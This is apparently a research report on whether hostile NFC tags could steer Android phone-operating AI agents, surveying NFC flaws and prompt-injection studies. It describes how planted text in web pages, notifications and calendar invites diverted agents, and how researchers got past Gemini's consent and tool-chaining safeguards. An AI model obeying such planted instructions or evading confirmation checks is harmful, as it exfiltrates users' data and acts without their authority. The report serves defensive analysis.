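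The maximum scores may not reflect a separate assessment of each flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0083* (2026) reproduces the record of an unrelated memory error in Android's NFC code, from the same batch. Google again describes the effect as local but gives a score of 10, with every factor rated as it was for the previous flaw. The same is true of CVE-2026-0082. Three different flaws are unlikely to match so closely, so the written descriptions are probably a better guide than the scores.

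MITRE's *CVE-2026-0082* (2026), the official record for that flaw, places it in the part of the tag dispatcher that starts apps. An unsafe default value could automatically give an app a "special app access" permission. MITRE doesn't specify which permission, but Android's "Launch via NFC" list is under that heading, and apps added to it are allowed by default. If the flaw concerns this list, it affected which apps could start in response to tags. It would still be a way for an app to gain an advantage, and the record again describes the effect as local.

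There is no sign that anyone had exploited these flaws when Google disclosed them. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-0081 on 17 June, the day of publication. The MITRE record includes the same finding for CVE-2026-0082. An assessment from the first day can't rule out later attacks. Tenable's *CVE-2026-0081* (2026) gives a statistical forecast of about a 0.2% chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days.

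According to Vulners' copy of Google's *Android 17 Security Release Notes*, Android 17 phones have the fixes if their security patch level is 1 July 2026 or later. The patch level is a date in the phone's settings that shows how recent its security fixes are.

Pixel phones received a fix for another NFC flaw in September. OSV's *PUB-A-522375531* (2026) describes a memory error, CVE-2026-57014, in code that seems to handle the NFC chip's response when it starts up. The description mentions only local escalation of privilege and doesn't refer to tags. This flaw is different from the one that let a tag install an app, although their numbers are close and Google fixed both in the same month.

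### What came from design and what came from bugs

Bermejo and Hui call the automatic opening of links a vulnerability, although Android's developers built it on purpose. If someone touches a phone to a tag on a poster, treating the touch as a request to open the link is defensible. That is much harder to defend when the tag is hidden, because someone who puts a phone in a pocket with a tagged banknote has not asked to open a link.

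| Effect | Cause | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tag opens a web page without asking | Design | Still standard, though some phones add a prompt |
| A tag starts an installed app | Design | Still possible, with new limits in Android 17 |
| A tag's text appears inside Android's own question | Design | Maruyama and colleagues documented it in 2017, and wording varies by phone |
| A tag runs code directly | Memory bugs in Android 2.3 | Newer versions are not vulnerable to Miller's attack |
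| A page opened by a tag runs code | Browser bug in Android 4.0.1 | Affected phones received newer versions |
| An installed app fakes or alters a tag's contents in the Tags app | Missing check in Tags | Google fixed it in Android 10 only |
| A tag installs and starts an app on a Pixel | Bug, under undisclosed conditions | Google fixed it in September 2026 |
| Someone with local access gains extra privileges through NFC software | Bugs in Android 17 | Google's fixes come with the July 2026 patch level |

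Two of the attacks fit neither category. False touches exploit the physics of touchscreens, and the imagined bank transfer would exploit a careless bank. Changing how Android handles tags would make both attacks harder to start but wouldn't remove either weakness.

Google can also change its mind about what counts as a bug. If CVE-2026-0082 concerns the "Launch via NFC" list, Google has since treated at least one form of automatic permission as a security flaw. It could also decide that opening links automatically is a flaw and fix it, for example by switching on the dialog it has already written.

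The bugs had more dramatic effects than the design choices, but each affected only particular versions or models, and an update could remove it. The design choices affect far more phones and remain after updates, so an attacker might not need a bug to reach a phone agent.

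## How easily do planted instructions steer phone-operating agents?

An NFC tag can open a web page on an Android phone without exploiting a bug, but for an agent this matters only if text on the page can change what the agent does. Researchers have tested agents with instructions planted in notifications, web pages, reviews, messages and calendar entries. The attacks' success rates range from zero to 100%. The success rate depends largely on which model runs the agent, whether the user's task leads the agent to the planted text, and how closely the attacker has tailored that text to the task.

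### The accessibility tree and the screenshot

Phone agents observe the screen through the accessibility tree, screenshots or both. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined five open frameworks. Four work from screenshots alone, and one also uses a structured description of the interface. MobileRun and Minitap's mobile-use rely more on the tree.

Each app supplies its own part of the tree. When a messaging app displays a conversation, it gives Android the text of every message along with the buttons, and Android makes all of it available to the agent's software. The tree can show which app an element belongs to but not who wrote the words in it, so a stranger's message has the same kind of entry as one from the user's sister.

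A model given a screenshot has to read the text from the image. A shop's own notice and a customer's review may appear close together in the same typeface, and a notification from another app can appear over both. According to *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents that see only pixels can't reliably tell an app's own interface from content that its users wrote.

Text from almost any app can therefore reach the model through either channel. An attacker only needs to put text somewhere the agent has a reason to look, and doesn't need access to the agent itself.

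### Nine places for an instruction

Deivasigamani and colleagues compared nine such places. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as checking the weather or reading out a contact's details, and planted an instruction somewhere the agent would encounter it. In eight of the nine places, the instruction was to leave the task, open Android's settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the answer. A build number identifies the installed software and is harmless to reveal, so requesting it is a safe way to test whether the agent obeys.

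The ninth place was an AppCard, an app-specific guide that MobileRun consults while planning. An AppCard never appears on the screen, so an attacker would need a way to alter the agent's own guidance. The text planted there was an instruction to take a different unauthorized action, such as passing on what the agent had read.

The experiments used Samsung Galaxy phones and two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. MobileRun ran in four set-ups, with and without a planning stage and with and without screenshots. Mobile-Use ran in one, which included screenshots. Each combination had five trials, for a total of 340 on MobileRun and 80 on Mobile-Use. The AppCard test applied only to MobileRun's planning set-ups.

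The attack success rates for each place were:

| Where the text was | What the user asked for | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A check of new notifications | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the same app | The weather, from Chrome | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Overlay from another app | A summary of a Telegram message | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |
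| Hidden text in an app | A summary of the app's contents | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Web page | A summary of its terms and conditions | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Calendar entry | A summary of the day's events | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Note | A summary of a grocery list | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contact | The contact's details | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |
| AppCard | The latest email | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

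An overlay is a window that appears on top of whatever the user or agent was looking at.

The web page is the closest of the nine places to what a tag would usually open. The most resistant pairing, Qwen in Mobile-Use, did worst there. It ignored the planted text or failed to finish the attack in most places, but on the web page the attack succeeded in four out of five trials.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also recorded how far each attack got. They counted "context drift" when the agent took the planted instruction into its reasoning, memory or plan, but not when it only mentioned the planted text in its summary. They counted an "unauthorized action" when the agent made at least one move towards the attacker's goal, such as opening the settings. An attack succeeded only if the agent finished the attacker's task and disclosed the result.

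| Framework and model | Context drift | Unauthorized action | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.544 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.150 |

The gaps between these columns matter most for Qwen in Mobile-Use, which took an unauthorized step in 11 of 40 trials but finished the attack in only 6. The attack required finding a build number, which takes several steps. For an attack that needs only one tap, the rate of unauthorized actions is probably a better guide to the risk.

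In MobileRun with planning and screenshots, Gemma drifted in four of five trials, adopting the instruction from the Chrome overlay, but never acted on it. Drift is the least certain of the three measures because the researchers had to judge it partly from the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Where 0.822 and 0.544 come from

The MobileRun figures of 0.822 and 0.544 match the averages of the nine rates in each MobileRun column, with every place weighted equally. Neither can be the success rate across all 170 trials with each model, because neither gives a whole number of successes. Equal weighting raises the average because the AppCard always worked but had only ten trials per model, against 20 for each of the other places.

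With every trial weighted equally, the attacks succeeded in 138 of 170 trials with Gemma (0.812) and 88 of 170 with Qwen (0.518). Without the AppCard, the rates are 0.800 and 0.488, which are fairer to compare with Mobile-Use because it has no AppCards.

Even that comparison mixes different set-ups. Mobile-Use always had screenshots and several cooperating components, so its nearest equivalent is MobileRun with planning and screenshots. Across the eight places that both frameworks share, attacks on that version of MobileRun succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with Gemma and 18 of 40 with Qwen. The corresponding counts for Mobile-Use were 30 with Gemma and 6 with Qwen.

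Deivasigamani and colleagues conclude that Mobile-Use appears more robust overall, but on this closer comparison it was much more robust with Qwen and, if anything, less robust with Gemma. The framework's effect seems to depend on the model, though two models are too few to show how.

There were also only five trials per combination, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single cell of the table. For example, the web-page result for Qwen in Mobile-Use, four successes out of five, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

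### When the task leads to the planted text

In most of these tests, the user's request sent the agent to the planted text. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page is telling the agent to read all of it, which gives the agent some reason to treat everything there as relevant. People do make such requests, so the tests are realistic in that respect, but they don't measure how often an agent would come across hostile text that the user hadn't directed it to.

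Unlike the other attacks, the two overlays appeared while the agent was working on a task the user had requested, and they were among the least successful. With Qwen in MobileRun, the overlay from another app succeeded in one of 20 trials, and neither overlay succeeded with Qwen in Mobile-Use. Gemma was much easier to divert, with success rates between 0.50 and 0.75.

If a tag opened a page during an unrelated task, the agent's situation would be closer to the overlay tests than to the web-page test. The web-page test would be the better comparison if the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever the tag opened. These comparisons are inferences, because none of the tests used a tag.

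The wording of the instructions also differed between locations. The notification, the overlays and the hidden text carried the same general-purpose instruction. For the web page, calendar, note and contact, the researchers adapted the text so that the extra step seemed to be part of the user's task. Wording can't fully explain the differences in success rate, though, because the hidden text used the general instruction and still had success rates of 0.95 and 0.65 in MobileRun.

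### Text that only the agent can read

For the hidden-text test, the researchers built an app that displayed harmless content and exposed an instruction only through the accessibility tree. Screenshots made little difference in this test, although they could have let the agent notice that the instruction was not visible on the screen. With screenshots, the attack on MobileRun succeeded in all ten trials with Gemma and six of ten with Qwen. Across all the places where instructions were planted, screenshots lowered the average attack success rate with Gemma from 0.89 to 0.62 when MobileRun used planning, but without planning the rate rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90.

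A model can also read text in a screenshot that a person can't see, either because the text is too faint or because it falls in a part of the image where the phone's physical display has no visible pixels. Zhang and colleagues studied this on AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Their paper was the source of news reports in July 2026 about five vulnerable phone-agent frameworks. Antipov (2026), in *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан*, a Russian report of 22 July, links to it directly.

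Every framework tested was vulnerable to at least six of seven attacks. Some exploited differences between human and machine vision, and others exploited the way these frameworks pass screenshots, typed text and commands between the phone and a connected computer. The researchers assumed that a malicious app was already on the phone, so a stranger who could only publish a web page or write an NFC tag could not carry out the attacks as tested.

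"Success" also had a narrower meaning than a reader might assume from the headline number. In the hidden-text tests, an attack succeeded if the model could read the text. The test of very faint text used a neutral sentence that didn't ask the agent to do anything. Six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read it every time. These results are strong evidence that hidden text gets through to the model, but they provide no evidence about whether those models would have obeyed an instruction.

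Antipov blurs this distinction by telling readers that an assistant will carry out the hidden command. Two other results come closer to showing that agents do this. When a malicious app covered a login screen with an imitation, all five agents tried to log in through the imitation in every trial. In a separate demonstration, the researchers combined several weaknesses so that AppAgent followed planted text and ran a command on the connected computer.

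Agents built into a phone's operating system don't need a connected computer, so those weaknesses wouldn't apply to them directly. But any agent that works from screenshots might still read something different from what a person sees.

### Ordinary reviews and messages

An attacker doesn't have to hide the instructions. Guo and colleagues tested text placed where an app's users normally write, such as reviews, comments and profiles.

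The researchers began with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software found the areas of each screen that a user could control, wrote text to fit each area and the attacker's aim, and redrew the image in the app's style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots covering 11 aims, such as getting the agent to follow an account, grant a permission or tap something other than what the user wanted. Each model received one screenshot and one harmless task, and chose the next action. The attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action.

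Attack success rates were similar across the five models, from 23.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. They varied far more with what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Text that encouraged the agent to wait or open a link worked best, with success as high as 88% for one combination of aim and model. Getting an agent to go back, press and hold an item or type the attacker's text was much harder. Average success also varied by app, from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, a difference Guo and colleagues attribute to how much user-written content is visible on the screen.

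Human raters scored the realism of these screenshots at 3.02 out of 5, compared with 2.52 for those from an earlier benchmark. But realism scores from a language model had almost no correlation (-0.03) with each sample's success in steering an agent. Agents were about as likely to follow planted text that looked slightly wrong as text that looked genuine.

The experiment stopped after one action, so it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake on the next screen or how much harm would have followed.

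A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues didn't measure how the models behaved on the unaltered screenshots. Agents make mistakes without any attacker, and a wait or swipe unrelated to the planted text would still have counted as a successful attack. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing tasks where some user-written area was a plausible rival to the correct target, but that could just as easily have encouraged ordinary mistakes. The figures of 23% to 30% are best treated as an upper estimate of the planted text's effect in that single step.

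### When the attacker can rehearse

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between careless and careful attacks. It uses 83 tests in 12 apps, based on a collection of long tasks that take about 28 steps on average. In 44 tests, the planted text was in ordinary content, such as an email or a product page. In the other 39, it was in a fake dialog box, like one an altered copy of an app could display.

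The researchers tested three agents. One used Gemini-3.1-Pro alone, and another combined it with a smaller model that locates items on the screen. The third used GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model small enough to run on a device.

The researchers first reused templates from earlier benchmarks, changing only the task-specific details. They then used their own system, MobileProbe, which observed each agent doing the task without an attack, picked a promising moment to interfere and wrote text for that screen. If the attack failed, MobileProbe used the agent's reaction to revise the text and tried again, for up to 15 live runs.

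| Agent | Success with fixed templates | Success with MobileProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 8.0% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.5% | 85.1% |

Gemini looks fairly safe against the fixed templates, and much safer than the small model, but that advantage disappears against an attacker who can practise and revise. The revisions accounted for most of the attack's success against Gemini, which fell to 28.5% when the researchers switched them off.

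MobileProbe stopped searching at its first success, so the 85% figure measures how often it found something that worked within its search budget, not the chance that a given text would work the first time an agent saw it. MobileProbe also knew the user's task and had watched the agent perform it. An attacker writing a tag could rehearse on their own phone, but would have to guess what a passing user had asked an agent to do. This suggests that a typical tag would do worse than 85%, though how much worse is unknown.

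In many cases the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Jin and colleagues found that when attacks succeeded in stealing information or making unauthorized changes, in tasks the agent could normally complete, Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of cases and GUI-Owl in 46.4%. A more capable agent may therefore be harder to catch, because it can follow the attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task.

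Jin and colleagues also found that older tests may understate the danger, because two agents can take different routes through the same task and one may never open the screen with the planted text. When a person chose in advance where to plant the text, the agents missed it in 12.0% to 22.9% of tests, which a benchmark would normally record as failed attacks. Choosing the location from each agent's own route reduced the misses to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

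*MobileWorldSafety*, an August 2026 benchmark, gives rates between these extremes for two models specialised in operating screens. Attacks affected GUI-Owl-1.5-32B in 44.3% of cases and MAI-UI-8B in 40.4%. These figures include cases in which the agent carried out only part of the attacker's goal. The researchers left safety instructions out of the prompts to measure the agents' basic behaviour, but a commercial product would probably include some.

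### Gemini as a finished product

Two investigations tested attacks on Google's public version of Gemini, with whatever safeguards were in place at the time. In both, Gemini took in hostile text mostly through built-in tools that read the user's calendar, email and notifications, so the results apply more to phone assistants than to agents that operate apps by tapping the screen.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions for Gemini in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacker usually needed only the victim's email address. The attack began when the user asked Gemini something ordinary, such as what was on the calendar that week, and Gemini read the planted text along with the genuine entries.

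The study lists 14 scenarios in five groups. Some affected only the conversation, for example by making Gemini insult the user or promote an investment. Others tried to change Gemini's long-term memory, misused the tool that had read the text (for instance, to delete a calendar event) or passed control to a different tool. In scenarios of this last kind, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the lights and started the boiler in a connected home.

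The fifth group is the most relevant to tags, because Gemini opened other apps on the phone. In one case it opened the browser at an address the attacker had chosen, which revealed the user's approximate location and started a download. In others, the address contained the titles of the user's meetings or the subject of an email, so opening it sent that information to the attacker's server. Gemini also opened Zoom, joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. These attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on the way Android lets one app start another.

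Google had tried to prevent one tool from immediately starting another. The researchers got around this by having Gemini wait for the user's next reply before acting, so even a "thanks" could trigger the action.

Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so their study shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. At least two of the 14 scenarios were not new demonstrations. For disinformation they rely on another researcher's earlier work, and they describe a self-spreading email attack as an extension of what they had shown. They rate 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, based on their own assessment of likelihood and harm, but the ratings in the paper put ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) in that range.

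The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, handling suspicious web addresses more strictly and improving the classifiers that look for planted instructions. It said it had tested these measures and deployed them to all users before the study became public. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on their own accounts.

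Or Yair then tested the new defences for the security company SafeBreach. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the earlier delaying trick now failed every time. But Gemini's voice assistant could still read hostile text in a notification from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages or any other app that let a stranger reach the phone.

The new attack exploited the way Gemini checked for consent. Gemini appeared to accept a "yes" if its previous output had asked for permission. The planted text made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user was unlikely to notice or understand, alongside a harmless question that the user did hear. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as approval for the attacker's action.

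With this method, SafeBreach reproduced most of the earlier effects, including control of home devices. Gemini could again open Zoom and stream video, this time by following a redirect from a web address that had passed Google's safety check. For the demonstration, SafeBreach set up the test phone to treat a local server as that website. In two new effects, Gemini saved a false detail to its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's messages. It could also attribute an invented message to one of the user's real contacts.

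SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its servers and that researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach published the details only in June 2026, so news coverage that summer described a flaw Google had already dealt with.

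In both investigations, Google's fixes stopped the attacks that researchers had reported, but in the first case a researcher bypassed the fixes within months. There is no public evidence that anyone has bypassed the November 2025 fix, but SafeBreach doesn't claim that the underlying weakness is gone.

### Models that the experiments left out

Most of the detailed evidence concerns open-weight models with no more than 35 billion parameters. Researchers can run these models cheaply and repeat the tests, but a company wouldn't necessarily use them in a flagship assistant. Gemini-3.1-Pro is probably the most capable model cited here with a published attack rate, and newer models have since overtaken it. Claude Opus 4.5 appears only in the test of whether models could read faint text.

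Stronger models are not necessarily harder to steer. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted the fixed templates far better than GUI-Owl, and the largest Qwen3-VL model in Guo and colleagues' tests was somewhat harder to divert than the smallest. But Gemma and Qwen3.6 behaved very differently despite their similar size, so training may matter as much as scale. MobileProbe's tuned attacks worked equally well on Gemini and on a model small enough to run on a phone.

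The most direct test for Android users would have Gemini operate real apps through Computer Control. That feature launched in March 2026, after Google had fixed the problems found in both Gemini investigations. Jin and colleagues tested a Gemini model, but on an emulated phone in their own research set-up, so their results don't include the effect of Computer Control's safeguards.

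## Which parts of URI spoofing carry over to an agent that reads a tag?

In URI spoofing with a tag, Android first opens an address that an attacker chose, and the user then mistakes the page for the one they expected. The first step happens whether or not an agent is running, but the second changes a great deal because a language model may now read the page and decide what to do next. The research on tags is therefore good evidence of how a hostile page could get onto a phone's screen, but not of how an agent would respond to it.

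### Fixed rules and free text

| | Android reading a tag | A phone agent reading a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the content | Tag dispatch, by fixed rules | A language model, by working out what the text means |
| What form it must take | A record of a type that Android recognises | Any text the model can read |
| What limits its effect | Which apps are installed and what they accept | What the agent has permission to do |
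| Whose authority it uses | The receiving app's | The user's, in every app the agent can operate |
| What counts as a fix | A rule that blocks the case every time | A check outside the model, because training only makes failures rarer |

Android reads a tag's first record as a set of fixed fields and handles each type of record by a rule that Google publishes, so rewording a sentence stored on the tag as plain text can't change which app opens.

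Rewording the text that an agent reads can change what the agent does. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested models with text planted in one Android app to redirect a message to an attacker. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, chose the attacker's target in 6 of 20 trials with the original text and in all 45 trials with four other styles. Other parts of the set-up also changed between these runs, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

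Some phone agents combine fixed rules with a model's judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, analysed nine phone agents and found that some, especially those built by phone manufacturers, relied on hand-written workflows. In such an agent, the model mainly interprets the user's request, and a script chooses the steps. Planted text could presumably influence fewer decisions there than in an agent whose model chooses every tap.

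The difference in authority matters more. A tag can ask Android to open something, and the app that opens then works within its own permissions. An agent can move between apps with the user's permissions in each. Ahn and Lee point out that when an agent asks another app to do something, Android can confirm which app made the request but not where the request's content came from. A message the user dictated and one the agent copied from an advertisement both appear to come from the agent.

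The two mechanisms can also combine. Wu and colleagues found that some agents open apps by sending an Android intent themselves. The intent is properly formed, but the model's decision to send it may be based on anything the model has read. Android can therefore process the intent as designed and still do something the user never wanted.

The fixes for URI spoofing and for attacks on an agent also differ. Android 17's permission against forged NFC intents is a fixed rule that developers can test. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that training makes a model less likely to take unauthorized actions but can't rule them out. They would put the decisive check outside the model, when the agent tries to act.

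### Where an agent would meet the museum's page

Suppose a visitor asks a phone agent when a museum closes, then touches the phone to the harmless tag at the entrance. Android reads the web address from the tag, and the browser opens the page with the opening hours. If the agent works on the phone's ordinary screen, its next screenshot or copy of the accessibility tree will probably include that page. The agent then reports the closing time.

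In this example the agent reads a page that Android opened because of the tag, not the tag itself. The browser may show the page's address, and a model that checks it might occasionally notice a mismatch that the visitor missed. But the agent's input doesn't include the poster or any note that the address came from a tag, so the agent can't notice, for instance, that someone has stuck a new tag over the old one.

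The agent may not know which website supplied the words it is reading. Many pages include material from other sites, such as a ticket seller's panel on the museum's page. Ahn and Lee built a test page that embedded a document from a different web origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. The browser had a record of both origins, but the accessibility data that Ahn and Lee inspected identified only the app displaying the page. The only web addresses in that data came from the address bar, which doesn't show where embedded material comes from.

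Ahn and Lee found the same gap on an unmodified copy of Android 16. They used WebView, the component that lets apps display web pages, in both tests, and they don't claim that every version behaves this way or that no accessibility feature could recover the origin. Still, an agent relying on the data they inspected could receive the museum's opening hours and the ticket seller's text under the same app name.

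Knowing the origin wouldn't settle whether the agent should act. Ahn and Lee would require separate checks that the source is acceptable and that the user authorized the action. The genuine museum page is a good source for the closing time, but the visitor hasn't asked the agent to buy a ticket, even if the page recommends it.

Gemini works on a virtual display, so it would probably miss the page. An agent might also miss a tag that held a sentence instead of a link, because an app would first have to accept plain text from tags and display it. These are inferences from how Android and the agents work.

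### The case for carry-over

Both mechanisms let someone with no authority over a phone direct a program that its owner trusts. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection partly by the source's lack of authority. A stranger who replaces the museum's tag also lacks authority. They can't unlock the visitor's phone, yet it opens whatever page they chose. The stranger doesn't have to be present when this happens, and neither does someone who plants text for an agent to find later.

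A more persuasive argument than the analogy is that a tag can open a web page, and instructions planted in web pages are already known to work on agents that see them. In the web-page tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, between 60% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the framework and model. A model reads the same words however the page was opened, so there is no obvious reason why an identical page would be harmless when a tag opens it.

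An agent may also remove a safeguard that people provide automatically. A visitor who scans a tag for opening hours and gets something odd could close the page, but an agent may keep going, and the apps it operates will usually treat its taps as the user's.

Developers also can't solve the problem by having agents ignore everything except the user's request, because some tasks depend on details found elsewhere. Ahn and Lee examined the sensitive details, such as recipients and account numbers, that agents need for the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used security test. Of 81 such details, 44 appeared in the agent's surroundings but not in the user's request. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the count was 25 of 57. In one task, the user asks for a meeting with the same participants as an earlier one, and those participants are listed only in the calendar.

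### The case against carry-over

The rate at which phones open addresses from tags can't establish how likely an agent is to follow the text on the page. Android reliably opens the page an address selects because Google built it to do so, and Android's role ends when an app opens the page. A planted instruction has to lead a model away from what the user asked, and developers train models to resist that.

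Calling both cases a "confused deputy" can hide this difference. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its input, whereas Norm Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time. The attacker's request also arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command to a program. And authority is spread among the user, the company that deploys the agent, the agent and the services it uses, so there are more places where someone could stop a bad request or the original limits could get lost.

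Some models may also be hard to divert. In Ahn and Lee's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two Gemini models never chose the attacker's target, in 49 to 59 trials each. Two smaller open models often chose it, Phi-3-mini in 19 of 20 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 22 of 36. The commercial and open models faced different sets of attacks, so these results don't rank them fairly.

Ahn and Lee warn that a score of zero doesn't prove a model is robust. Even if the trials were independent and equally difficult, zero successes in 49 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. A more determined attacker might also do much better. Jin and colleagues tested both fake dialog boxes and ordinary text, such as emails and posts, and reported the results separately. The ordinary text is closer to a web page. Against Gemini-3.1-Pro, ordinary text from fixed templates succeeded in 10.6%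 of cases, compared with 81.8% for text that their system had revised in response to the agent's behaviour.

A tag can deliver a page to an agent's phone almost exactly as it does in URI spoofing, but evidence that the agent will obey the page has to come from research on prompt injection. The risk depends heavily on whether the agent can see the browser that the tag opens. If it can, the fact that opening a page doesn't guarantee obedience is limited reassurance, because instructions planted in web pages have often worked on agents. If it can't, the tag has only done what tags could already do before phone agents existed.

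### Four conditions

For a tag to steer an agent, all of these must hold:

1. The phone reads the tag.
2. The tag's contents, or the page they open, reach the agent.
3. The model adopts the instruction.
4. The agent is allowed to act on it.

Tests show directly that phones read hostile tags. Maruyama and colleagues, among others, made phones open addresses from tags without prompting the user. No agent was running in those tests, but an agent that only reads and taps the screen shouldn't affect whether the NFC chip detects a tag.

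No published test appears to show a tag's contents reaching an agent. The nearest evidence comes from overlay tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, in which an unexpected window appeared during an unrelated task and some agents acted on its text. New material on the screen can therefore enter the model's input, but the researchers had placed it where the agent would encounter it. In tests by Jin and colleagues, some agents missed text that had been planted for them.

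A page opened by a tag would probably fill the screen, which would make it hard for an agent to miss. But the page might appear just after the agent had captured its last view of the screen, and the agent might respond by returning to the app it was using. The biggest gap in the evidence is whether the page's text would enter the agent's input. A researcher could test this fairly easily with a harmless page.

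Much more evidence exists on whether models adopt instructions, but all of it comes from channels other than NFC. A model that adopts an instruction doesn't always complete the attack. In the Mobile-Use tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, Qwen adopted the instruction more than twice as often as it finished the attacker's task.

Whether the agent is allowed to act depends on the product and on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues examined nine agents available by May 2025. All four commercial agents could ask the user to step in, but only one of the five research systems could. Current products may differ. The build-number attacks provide little evidence about such safeguards, because an agent wouldn't normally ask permission to look up a build number.

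Ahn and Lee's experiments show why adoption and permission need separate treatment. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the attacker's target in all ten trials, but a check outside the model withheld every message. The check was far from ready for use, because it also withheld all ten legitimate messages that the researchers' test software submitted after the agent had read untrusted content. A confirmation step can also allow an action the user never approved, as when SafeBreach got Gemini to accept a user's answer to one question as approval for something else.

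### The missing test and the Snyk warning

No English-language paper or web page appears to report a test of a phone-operating agent with a hostile tag. Relevant work could exist in Chinese, since Chinese companies make many of the leading phone agents.

One published warning mentions both NFC tags and indirect prompt injection. *core-nfc*, an automated audit by the security company Snyk dated 25 April 2026, rates a "skill" as medium risk. A skill is a set of instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of job. The stated reason for the rating is that the skill processes data from physical tags, which Snyk describes as untrusted content that "the agent interprets and can act on".

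But the skill is a coding guide. Its installation page, skills.sh's *core-nfc*, describes instructions for reading and writing tags on an iPhone with Apple's NFC software. An agent uses the guide to write code for an app. When someone later holds an iPhone to a tag, the app receives the data, and the agent that wrote the code normally isn't involved. Snyk's description seems to confuse the agent with the app. An app that passed tag data to a language model could be at risk, depending on how its developer built it.

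A second automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *core-nfc* (2026), instead rates the same skill as safe and describes it as an educational resource for iOS developers. The two audits' timestamps match to the minute.

Snyk's *indirect-prompt-injection* (2026) also applies the warning code W011 to a skill that teaches agents to defend themselves against planted instructions, because the skill tells them to use the defence when they read outside material. That finding scored 1.00, higher than the NFC guide's 0.80. The code therefore seems to mark contact with outside content in general. Its use on the NFC guide doesn't mean that anyone tested an attack, and the guide concerns neither Android nor an agent that operates a phone.

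Research on written signs is more relevant here. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that sorts objects under the control of a model that interprets images. The researchers tried 20 texts planted in the robot's view, across three physical layouts, and found the system "meaningfully vulnerable", although simple defences substantially reduced the risk. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies cameras on wearable devices, notes that few researchers have examined instructions planted in physical surroundings.

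These experiments make it more plausible that a model would adopt an instruction from a physical object. But a camera puts the words on a sign directly into the model's input, while a tag's contents must first pass through Android and an app, so experiments with signs can't show that a tag's text would reach a phone agent.

### A sum with one invented number

Without a direct test, it is tempting to multiply figures from different studies. Suppose that one tap in ten on a hostile tag exposed an agent to the attacker's text. That figure is invented. The attack success rates are the lowest and highest overall figures from Deivasigamani and colleagues:

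- 0.10 × 0.150 = 0.015
- 0.10 × 0.822 = 0.082

The result is between about 1.5 and 8 successful attacks for every 100 taps on a hostile tag, assuming exposure happens once in ten taps. If it happened once in a hundred, both numbers would be ten times smaller. No published measurement shows which rate is more realistic, so the range isn't a forecast.

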